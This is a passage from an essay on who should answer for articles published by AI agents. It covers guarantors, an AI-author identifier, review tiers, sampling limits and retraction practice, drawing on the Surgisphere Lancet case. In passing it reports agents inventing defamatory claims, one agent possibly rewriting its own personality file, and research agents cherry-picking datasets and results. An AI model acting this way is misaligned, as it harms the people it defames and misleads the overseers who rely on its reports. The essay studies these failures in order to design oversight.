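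The original *Lancet* paper had given readers a different impression. For Better Science's *Would Lancet and NEJM retractions happen if not for COVID-19 and chloroquine?* (2020), a blog post that is scathing about the authors, quotes the paper's declarations. According to these, Desai had supervised and performed the data collection and statistical analysis, Mehra and Patel had designed and supervised the study, and all four authors had approved the final version. The paper also declared that Mehra (the corresponding author) and Patel "had full access to all the data in the study" and final responsibility for the decision to submit. *JAMA* requires a very similar declaration.

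This may be because they had seen results rather than records. Mehra told *Science* that he had personally reviewed Surgisphere's analyses. But an analysis can be consistent with false records, so he could not have learned from reviewing it whether the patients existed. He later admitted that he "did not do enough to ensure that the data source was appropriate", in a statement quoted in ACSH's *Eminence over Evidence*.

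Marshall (2020), in *Fixing chains of trust in health research*, argues that the paper's own list of contributions made the weakness plain. Because only Desai held the data, others could detect a problem in the data only if it also showed in the manuscript. The list showed who controlled the evidence, as Rennie, Yank and Emanuel had wanted, so editors or reviewers could have asked about it before publication.

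Marshall, a doctor and researcher in health informatics, proposes that guarantors, co-authors and editors ask, "Can I, or someone I trust, vouch for each aspect of the study?" The words "or someone I trust" would have allowed Mehra and Patel to answer yes because they trusted Desai. A guarantor who relies on somebody else therefore needs a reason to trust them that does not come only from that person.

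Mehra and Patel largely had the other three abilities. They controlled the submission, they were senior heart specialists, and they responded to critics. This helps explain why the paper lasted 13 days, while the glyphosate review lasted about 25 years. But without the raw data, they could not defend the paper or say what was wrong with it.

ICMJE's new rule would have required one of the academics to access the primary data before publication. An academic with Surgisphere's full dataset could have searched it for implausible entries, but would also have had to contact some of the hospitals to confirm that it was genuine. *The Lancet*'s publishing group now wants at least one reviewer who knows the dataset, plus a review by a data scientist when the dataset is very large. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist at Yale, doubts that this is realistic for private databases. In MDedge's *Could the Surgisphere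 Lancet and NEJM retractions debacle happen again?*, he said that "ultimately, it boils down to trust" because no journal can audit them.

### Guaranteeing an agent's articles

The operator in the clinic example is in almost the opposite position to Mehra and Patel. The operator can probably obtain the evidence but hasn't looked at it, and nobody knows how to reach them.

| Ability | Mehra and Patel, for the *Lancet* paper | Operator, for the clinic article |
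|---|---|---|
| Access to the material | No: Surgisphere kept the raw data | Yes, if the agent saved its logs and sources |
| Power over publication | Yes: they had the final decision to submit | Yes, but they left the decision to the agent |
| Competence in the subject | Yes for the medicine | Unknown: they chose health news but may know little about licensing |
| Availability afterwards | Yes: they commissioned a review and retracted | No, unless they publish a name and address |

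For a news article, the agent's logs and the sources it read take the place of trial data. The guarantor needs saved copies of those sources, because a web page may change after the agent reads it. The agent's own summary is no substitute, because a summary of an invented source can look sound. An operator who read only the summary would be relying on it much as Mehra relied on Surgisphere's analyses.

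Access should not depend on another company's goodwill either. If a hosting service keeps the logs, the operator needs a contractual right to see them, as ICMJE advises for sponsored research. But a guarantor does not have to understand how the model works internally. AMA Style Insider's *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?* explains that *JAMA* and its sister journals hold authors responsible for the integrity of an AI tool's output. Authors can check that output against independent evidence, as the reporter who adopted the clinic article did. This is easier for the clinic article than for the *Lancet* paper because anyone can consult the regulator's register.

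Power over publication means being able to hold an article before release and withdraw it afterwards without asking permission. The operator of a personal site has this power, whereas Mehra and his co-authors had to ask a journal to retract their article. An employee who can only flag a doubtful article for a manager does not have it. If an agent posts overnight while its guarantor is asleep, the guarantor can only withdraw its mistakes in the morning, when readers and other websites may already have copied them. Articles that could seriously harm somebody should therefore wait until the guarantor releases them.

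A competent guarantor is harder to find for an agent than for a medical study. Smith worried about a guarantor who had to judge three disciplines in one paper, but an agent could cover a clinic's licence, a tax ruling and a bridge closure in one night. The operator could limit the agent to subjects the guarantor knows, or appoint a guarantor for each subject, much as Germany's media treaty lets websites divide responsibility. A single guarantor could also consult specialists, as newspaper editors do, but would need to know enough about each subject to recognise when to consult one.

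A guarantor must be able to recognise when a source is too good to be true. MDedge reports that Surgisphere's database had risen from relative obscurity, which should have made researchers hesitate. Similarly, someone who understands health regulation might wonder why an unlicensed clinic was still taking appointments.

To be available, a guarantor needs an address that somebody reads for as long as the article is online. If the guarantor dies before publication, BMJ requires a living author to take over. If the guarantor dies later, BMJ usually leaves the name in place and accepts a short published response giving a new contact. An operator is more likely to lose interest in an agent than to die while its articles are online, but somebody else still has to take over the complaints, and readers have to be told who it is.

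BMJ also allows authors to remain anonymous in exceptional cases, such as when a whistleblower's safety is at risk, if the editor knows who they are. A hosting site could hold an operator's name on the same terms and pass on complaints. Shambaugh would then not have had to appeal publicly to MJ Rathbun's operator, but the operator still would not have been an author of record, because the public would not have known who was answering for the attack.

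### Guaranteeing a process

An operator whose agent publishes hundreds of articles a day cannot check each one, but might be able to guarantee the system that produces them. An engineer certifies a lift in the same way, without checking every trip. The certificate covers the lift as the engineer inspected it, up to a stated load and for a stated period. Smith similarly suggested that a guarantor might want to confirm that the contributors' departments had high standards of ethics and supervision.

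The clinic's operator could make four promises about the agent:

- It will write only about local health services.
- It will save a copy of every source it uses.
- It will hold any article that accuses a named person or business of wrongdoing until somebody has checked it.
- The operator will investigate every complaint within two days.

The operator could keep these promises without reading most of the articles, and an outsider could check whether the operator had kept them. If the agent published the report about the clinic without holding it, the operator would have broken the third promise.

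The promises would not cover the truth of any single article. Suppose the agent did hold the report and a competent person checked it, but the regulator's register was out of date that day. The operator would have kept every promise, and the clinic would still be losing patients. A guarantee of the process therefore needs a separate commitment to correct mistakes and pay for the harm they cause, even when everyone followed the procedure. Levy's complaint about the loose reading of ICMJE's fourth criterion also applies here, because somebody can set up good procedures without being able to defend the result. Such a guarantee also would not let a publisher leave off the EU's AI label.

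The comparison with engineering also makes the guarantee sound stronger than it is. Engineers know a great deal about how steel cables wear, and a load test is a good guide to how a lift will behave next month. An agent's behaviour depends partly on what it reads that day, so a good record on inspection reports is a much weaker guide to how it will handle a lawsuit. The system itself may also change. MJ Rathbun's agent may have rewritten its own personality file, and its operator switched between models. A guarantor would have to notice any such change and then inspect the system again.

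The *Lancet* paper is a warning against accepting a description of a process in place of evidence. Mehra and colleagues described Surgisphere's procedures at length, including automated transfers that captured all of each hospital's data and a standardised data dictionary. They wrote that four features of the registry were certified under ISO 9001 and ISO 27001, international standards for quality management and information security. Neither standard certifies that a patient record is true. When the outside reviewers asked for the full audit report, Surgisphere withheld it, along with other documents. Someone who guarantees a process still needs access to evidence that the process exists and that people follow it.

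A guarantor can reasonably guarantee only the process for routine articles, such as lists of clinic opening hours, where a mistake is easy to correct and unlikely to ruin anyone. If an article accuses an identifiable person or business, the guarantor should check the text itself.

### The guarantor as scapegoat

Naming a guarantor could also make it easier to blame the wrong person. A company could give the title to a junior employee, publish thousands of unread articles under that employee's name, and dismiss the employee if an article is found to be defamatory. Some German newspapers did something similar when they employed "sitting editors" to serve their prison sentences. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can be blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside,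 but in her account the person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

The junior employee does not qualify. Under BMJ's wording, a guarantor controls the decision to publish, so a person without that control is a guarantor in name only. One practical test is whether the guarantor could stop an article tomorrow without risking their job. A guarantor also needs enough time to do the job properly, and nobody has that if the decisions on an article typically take 44 seconds, as they do at Acutus.

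Naming a guarantor does not release anyone else from responsibility. Smith wrote that contributors would remain fully responsible for their own contributions, and by the same reasoning a company remains responsible for how it set up its agent and how much it told the agent to publish. Smith also compared the guarantor to a minister, who may take the blame for a mistake they knew nothing about but has authority over the department that made it. A company should likewise choose a guarantor senior enough to shut the agent down.

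This reply depends on companies being honest about who has control. The *Lancet* paper stated that two people had full access to the data, but they turned out not to have the raw data. A journal's editors can at least ask which authors had access, but many agent-run sites have no independent editor who could ask. Outsiders would need evidence that the guarantor had used their power, such as a list of articles they had stopped.

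Some of Mehra's defenders saw him as a victim, and a surgeon who had worked with him told *Science* that he may have been "too trusting of this company". For Better Science rejects that defence and calls Mehra and Patel reckless for not verifying that the data existed. The retraction notices do not suggest that either of them altered data, and it would be unfair to blame them for whatever happened inside Surgisphere. But they were responsible for the declaration of full access, and they could have refused to submit the paper until they had seen the records. An operator who guarantees an agent's articles without access to its logs and sources would be at fault in the same way, even if the agent alone invented the false claim.

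## What naming an author of record would require in practice

To become the author of record for everything the agent publishes, the clinic's operator would need the agent's logs and sources. They would also have to prove who they are, agree to the role beforehand, publish a way to reach them, keep control over what goes online, promise to correct mistakes within a set time, and find someone to take over if they leave. Most of these arrangements already exist in journals, newspapers or ordinary business software, but someone who runs an agent from home probably has few of them.

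### A real person who has agreed to the role

The name has to lead to a real person or organisation, or the clinic will have nobody to write to or sue. This is fairly easy for companies, which public registers list with an address, but harder for individuals. Banks check identity documents before they open an account, but MJ Rathbun's operator could set up the agent's accounts without showing any. A hosting site could check documents only when a customer's agent publishes without review, which would spare human writers who have good reasons to use a pseudonym.

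The named person must also agree before anything is published under their name. *AICID* cites the case of Diomidis Spinellis, a researcher who found an AI-generated article that somebody had published under his name. An agent that can edit a website can put any name in the byline, so the site's operator should get consent directly from the person. Many journals email every listed author when a paper is submitted, so people can object, but websites rarely do this.

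A person's consent to be the author of record should specify the agent, the subjects it may cover and an end date. Someone who agreed in March to answer for an agent's local health coverage has not agreed to answer for the same agent's coverage of court cases a year later. Agreeing to the role also doesn't mean approving any particular article.

German press law and the European Commission's guidelines already expect some publishers to give contact details. A person has to read the messages about an agent's articles. The agent can acknowledge and sort complaints, but if it also decides what to do about them, the clinic is again dealing with the system that made the mistake.

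### An identifier for AI authors

In July 2026, Clément Vidal and Martin Monperrus, two of the three researchers who created Rachel So, proposed a way to link AI authors to people. Their AI Contributor IDentifier, or AICID, is modelled on ORCID, a free, persistent identifier that distinguishes researchers who share a name and connects each of them to their papers. ORCID had issued more than 25 million identifiers by 2025, but its terms allow only humans to register.

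Vidal and Monperrus set five requirements for AICID:

1. Every AICID links to the ORCID of at least one person, who must log in with it to authorise the registration.
2. Each AICID belongs to one AI author and lasts for as long as the operator considers it the same author.
3. The record gives the name and version of the model or system, the operator's identity and the date of creation.
4. Publishers can include the identifier in the data they send to Crossref and DataCite, two organisations that register research publications, so that databases can filter AI-written papers automatically.
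5. Anyone can look up the record in a public registry.

The record also gives the agent's name and type, and lists its papers, datasets and software. An editor who looked up Rachel So in such a registry would have seen that it was software and who ran it. So far, AICID is an alpha prototype that issues numbers and public profile pages. Vidal and Monperrus want a non-profit organisation to run it, settle disputes over misuse and charge publishers and universities a membership fee.

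False registration is a weakness. People can verify their identity with ORCID through their institution or by confirming an email address, but confirming an address shows only that somebody controls the mailbox. Vidal and Monperrus acknowledge that AI identities have already obtained identifiers on older systems meant for people. An operator could therefore invent a researcher, get them an ORCID, and link the agent to it. Accepting only ORCIDs that an institution has confirmed would make this harder but also exclude most hobbyists.

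AICID also depends on operators coming forward. MJ Rathbun's operator would not have registered, and a journal can't tell from a blank AICID field whether a paper came from an undeclared agent or a human author. Journals and hosting sites could require the identifier from anyone who declares an agent, but then declaring one becomes more trouble than hiding it. Operators need some benefit in return, such as permission to publish. aiXiv, a preprint server for AI-generated research, could offer this by requiring an AICID for submission, as Vidal and Monperrus suggest.

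Even an honest registration doesn't show that the operator has read anything. In *AICID*, the linked ORCID "identifies the responsible party" if a paper turns out to contain fabricated data. That would be very useful to the clinic, but readers could mistake the link for a sign that the operator had checked the article, as they did with guest authors' names.

The identifier may also outlast the system it describes. Vidal and Monperrus let operators decide whether a new model needs a new AICID, and suggest that the agent itself could have a say. An operator could therefore replace the whole system and keep an identifier with a good reputation. To make this visible, the record should list the date of every change of model.

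### Naming a checker for each part

In *Position*, Mo (2026) proposes "accountability mapping", which would name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution to a research paper. An agent receives an AICID when somebody registers it, whereas somebody would have to fill in Mo's map for every paper.

The map for the clinic article could have three entries, with one person responsible for confirming that the inspection took place, another for confirming what the inspectors wrote, and a third for checking the licence. If the operator could find nobody for the third entry, it would know before publication to remove the sentence about the licence.

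Somebody can accept responsibility for a check and never do it, so a name on the map could mean as little as a name in a byline. The map should therefore include the date of each check and the document used, so that a complainant can look at the same document. AICID and accountability mapping work best together, because the clinic can use the identifier to find out who runs the agent and the map to find out who is supposed to have checked the sentence about its licence.

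Companies have also built identity systems for agents outside academia, largely for security. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each of an organisation's agents its own entry in the organisation's account directory, so administrators can control what each agent can access. Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare supports, lets a website confirm who sent an automated request by checking a cryptographic signature. Systems like these could help a hosting site trace an article to an account, but they were designed to control access and don't commit anyone to dealing with a reader's complaint.

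### A record of how the agent produced the text

Anyone investigating a complaint needs to know what the agent was running on and what it had read. For research papers, Mo wants authors to give the model's version, settings and instructions, the service they used to access it, and the date. An archive should hold every prompt and output, with the time of each. For an agent that publishes news, it should also hold copies of the agent's sources.

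Mo cites a study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah that shows why the finished text isn't enough. They examined two open-source automated research systems and found four kinds of failure, including choosing favourable datasets and selecting the best results afterwards. Readers of the finished papers could easily have missed these problems, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them.

Much of the technology exists. Programmers routinely use software that saves every version of a file. Such software would have shown MJ Rathbun's operator when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared. Machine-learning engineers have tools that automatically log their experiments. Mo points out that these tools were made for engineering rather than for checking scientific claims, and that no major journal requires authors to submit such logs.

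Keeping complete records costs money and can endanger privacy. A log from a health story might contain a patient's name or a confidential email. The operator should therefore publish the short description of the model and sources, and release the full log only when a complaint or a court requires it. Outsiders learn little from a model's name, however, if nobody outside the company can use the model, as with the one behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

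### Control over publication

An author of record, like a guarantor, needs power over publication. Ordinary publishing software lets a site's owner give one account permission to write drafts and another permission to publish them. The operator should use these permissions instead of telling the agent to wait, because an agent may misread or lose an instruction.

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, makes a similar argument about teams of AI agents. An agent without access to a file cannot open it, whatever its instructions, while a company that tells its staff not to consult a file can only hope they comply. For the same reason, the publishing agent shouldn't have the password to the operator's account or be able to edit an article after the operator has approved it.

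### How much one person can check

Controls over publication help only if somebody has time to use them. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent posts 40 items a day, each 900 words long. At 240 words a minute, a person needs 150 minutes just to read them. Reading alone would not show whether a clinic still has its licence, so suppose that checking the facts takes another 15 minutes per item. Suppose also that 2% of the items contain a serious error, or 0.8 items a day on average, and that a proper check always finds it.

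| What the person does before publication | Time per day | Faulty items caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 40 items | 2 hours 30 minutes | Only those with errors visible in the text |
| Reads and checks all 40 | 12 hours 30 minutes | 0.8 |
| Reads and checks a random tenth | 1 hour 15 minutes | About 0.08 |

Checking every item is more than a full-time job. One person could manage to check a tenth of them, but would catch one faulty item every 12 or 13 days and let about 263 faulty ones a year be published.

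The agent could be publishing many serious errors even if the operator finds none in the samples. At four items a day, the operator will have checked 300 after 75 days. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that 300 randomly chosen items are all clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. After 300 clean items, the operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. The agent posts 14,600 items a year, so it could still be publishing up to 146 items with serious errors each year.

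To lower that limit to 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 clean items in a row, which would take more than two years. By then, the operator would almost certainly have changed the model, and the earlier results might not apply to the new one.

An error-free sample also provides little evidence about rare kinds of article, including accusations of wrongdoing, which are the most likely to ruin someone. If one article in a hundred makes such an accusation, a random sample of 300 will include about three. Finding that those three are accurate is very weak evidence that the next one will be.

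Sampling still helps measure how well the whole process works and can reveal serious failures. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 10%, the same daily sample would find a faulty item every two or three days. Sampling can replace a full check where an occasional mistake is tolerable and easy to fix. But it can't protect the clinic, whose article had a nine in ten chance of being published unchecked.

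### Which articles should wait for a person

Human reviewers should focus on the articles that could do the most harm. Mo suggests three levels of review for research: automated checks, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full human review of high-stakes claims. An operator could adapt this to publishing by sorting articles according to their subject.

| Type of article | Before publication | Afterwards |
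|---|---|---|
| About a named individual, or accusing an identifiable business | A person checks every claim and releases the article | The same person handles complaints |
| About health, law or money, where readers may act on it | A person who knows the subject checks every claim and releases the article | The same person handles complaints |
| Routine, such as opening hours, road closures or sports results | Automated checks on everything and human checks on a random tenth | The operator guarantees the process, corrects mistakes and pays for any harm |

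The report about the clinic would have had to wait for two reasons, because it accused a business and because it concerned health. The sorting depends on what an item claims, and an agent covering local health will also produce routine items.

Applied strictly, the rule would also hold back a concert programme because it names the musicians. Exempting a few specific kinds of page, such as concert programmes, is safer than a general exception for names copied from an official list. A list of defendants due in court is also an official list, and confusing two people called John Smith could do lasting damage.

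If the agent that invented the loss of the licence also sorts the articles, it might label that one routine. Simple triggers are cruder but harder to get wrong. The publishing software could hold any text that contains a person's name or words such as "licence", "arrested", "dose" or "refund", along with anything it can't classify. The person who samples routine articles should also check whether any belonged in another group.

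If 10 of the 40 daily items have to wait, checking them takes a little over three hours, and checking a tenth of the rest takes almost another hour. One person could do this alongside other work. If nearly everything has to wait, as it might for an agent that writes about court cases, one person working an eight-hour day could check about 25 items. The operator would then have to slow the agent down or hire another checker.

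Automated checks can reduce the number of bad drafts that reach a person. Waites describes a system in which one AI agent writes, a second checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The checker classified 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated and sent them back. A completed task took an average of 4.3 rounds and cost $0.29.

These are observations of one system across 474 tasks, with models from a single family, and Waites doesn't present them as a controlled experiment. But they suggest that a checker with access to the sources takes few enough resources to use on every routine article. The high rejection rate suggests that publishing unchecked first drafts would be unwise.

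An AI checker cannot replace the person for the other articles. Mo points out that people who don't trust an AI's work without verification have no better reason to trust an AI's verification of it. The system Waites describes wrote the paper about itself, but only after about 500 small composition projects under human direction. Waites also checked the output and signed the paper.

The rule can delay urgent news. If a water company warns at 3 a.m. that a town's supply is contaminated, an article about it would have to wait until somebody woke up. The agent could instead post the company's notice word for word with a link, because readers would know the warning came from the company. The agent's own advice about what is safe to drink should still wait.

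Mo would allow lighter oversight of agents that people have checked extensively in a particular field. This makes sense for routine articles, where the operator might sample fewer after a long run without errors and go back to sampling a tenth whenever the model changes. Extending it to accusations would be a mistake, because those articles are rare and an agent would build up a good record very slowly.

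### Correcting and withdrawing an article

COPE's guidelines for journals can be adapted to an agent's posts. *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) noted that its advice might apply to preprints and other published documents. *Retraction guidelines* (2025), which replaced it in September 2025, says that retraction is meant to correct the literature and alert readers to articles whose findings they cannot rely on. COPE stresses that retraction is not meant to punish authors, which should make it easier for an operator to admit a mistake.

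Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises when journals should correct an article, retract it or publish an expression of concern. Adapted to the clinic, with removal added from the 2019 version, the choices are:

| Action | When to take it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error leaves the main point standing | The article gives the wrong day for the inspection |
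| Warning notice | A complaint is credible, but nobody can settle it yet | The clinic disputes the report and the regulator has not replied |
| Withdrawal | The main claim is unreliable, or nobody can establish who answers for the article | The clinic still has its licence |
| Removal of the text | The article is clearly defamatory, invades privacy, breaks a court order or endangers health | The article also falsely accuses a nurse of stealing drugs |

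Withdrawal can be appropriate even when the facts are right. Retraction Watch reports that COPE's reasons for retraction now include "fictitious authorship" and undisclosed AI involvement. By that standard, a site should withdraw an accurate article published under an invented reporter's name with no mention of AI. For a website, it seems more sensible to let the owner republish the article with a truthful byline, since readers lose nothing they could rely on.

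A withdrawn article should normally stay online with a clear label. The 2019 guidelines recommend a notice that identifies the article, gives the reason, names whoever is withdrawing it and is free to read. If the text has to be removed, the title and authors should remain. That rule suits scientific papers, whose titles are usually neutral, but keeping a headline that the clinic has lost its licence would repeat the accusation, so the notice should describe the article instead of quoting the headline.

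Corrections need to be visible too. *Correction*, a notice from an academic journal, quotes a sentence as it first appeared and then as it should read, although the only difference is a letter after a date. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* describes a "stealth correction", in which a publisher replaced an image without telling readers and added a notice only months later, after researchers had complained. An agent could quietly rewrite its pages every hour, so the publishing software should keep each version and show readers what changed.

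At a journal, the editor decides whether to retract, even if the authors object. COPE makes an exception for editors who are compromised or have a conflict of interest. The operator of a personal site is author, editor and publisher at once, so they always have a conflict when somebody complains. They can handle the easy cases, but they should agree in advance to let an outsider, such as a press council or the hosting site, decide the disputed ones.

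COPE sets no deadline for retractions. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely. COPE recommends an expression of concern if resolving a credible complaint will take several months. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has identified many unreliable papers, considers the guidance too vague and wants journals to publish a notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract.

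Journals have used their freedom poorly. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* examined 97 articles with expressions of concern, and the median one had been in print for 2,444 days, or almost seven years, before readers got a warning. Those cases involved conflicts of interest, which can be hard to uncover. Somebody can look up a clinic's licence in minutes, so an operator can reasonably promise much more:

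- Within one day, reply to the complaint and put a warning on the article if the complaint is credible.
- Within two days, decide any complaint that a public record can settle.
- Within 14 days, decide everything else or explain the delay on the page.
- On the day of the decision, publish the correction or withdrawal.

The word "credible" matters because without it a business could get a warning put on any true story it disliked. The clinic should have to point to some evidence, such as its entry in the register, but it shouldn't have to prove its case first.

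One mistake may also affect several articles. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew its three mathematics manuscripts because a single sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. An operator who finds a false claim should search the agent's logs for other articles that used the same source or repeated the claim. In its new section on batch retractions, COPE recommends telling readers when an article belongs to a group with the same problem. This would help them judge the rest of the agent's work.

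### A successor

If the author of record leaves or dies, somebody else must take over handling complaints. A company can pass the job to another employee. An individual has to choose a successor who agrees to do it and can access the site and the logs.

The retracted glyphosate review led to a dispute over whom the journal should have consulted, because its authors had named nobody to answer for them. Borgert and colleagues, who include members of the journal's editorial board, complain that the editor went ahead when the surviving author did not reply, instead of contacting the other authors' estates, an associate of one author, and the Bayer scientists who had helped with the paper. Borgert and colleagues are defending the paper, however, and the Bayer scientists would hardly have been neutral witnesses.

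A successor can correct and withdraw old articles but can't honestly claim to have checked them. If no successor is available, the agent should stop publishing, and the hosting site should have permission to add warnings or take articles down. AICID could help because it requires a link to at least one person, so it would allow two.

### A sample statement

The statement below could appear under an article about the clinic's inspection. The people and the model are invented.

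> An AI agent wrote this article. Priya Nair, who owns this site, is its author of record. She checked every factual claim against the inspection report and the regulator's register, which she consulted on 3 December 2026. She approved this version at 8.40 a.m. on 4 December, and the agent cannot change it. The agent used Example Model 3, November 2026 version, with instruction file 14. Priya Nair keeps the agent's log and copies of its sources, and will share them with anyone who has a complaint, except for patients' private information. Readers can report mistakes to her at the email or postal address below. She will reply within one day and publish the outcome on this page. If she can no longer do this, Tom Ellis has agreed to take over.

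A routine article would need a different first paragraph: "An AI agent wrote this article, and no person checked it before publication. Priya Nair is responsible for the agent and will correct any mistakes."

Somebody could copy the longer statement and lie, as guest authors did when they signed journals' forms, but a complainant could test its details. The clinic could compare the article with the register, ask for the log, and see whether anyone had opened the draft before 8.40 a.m. If Nair's name appeared under 40 such statements every day, readers could work out that she was claiming more than 12 hours of checking a day.
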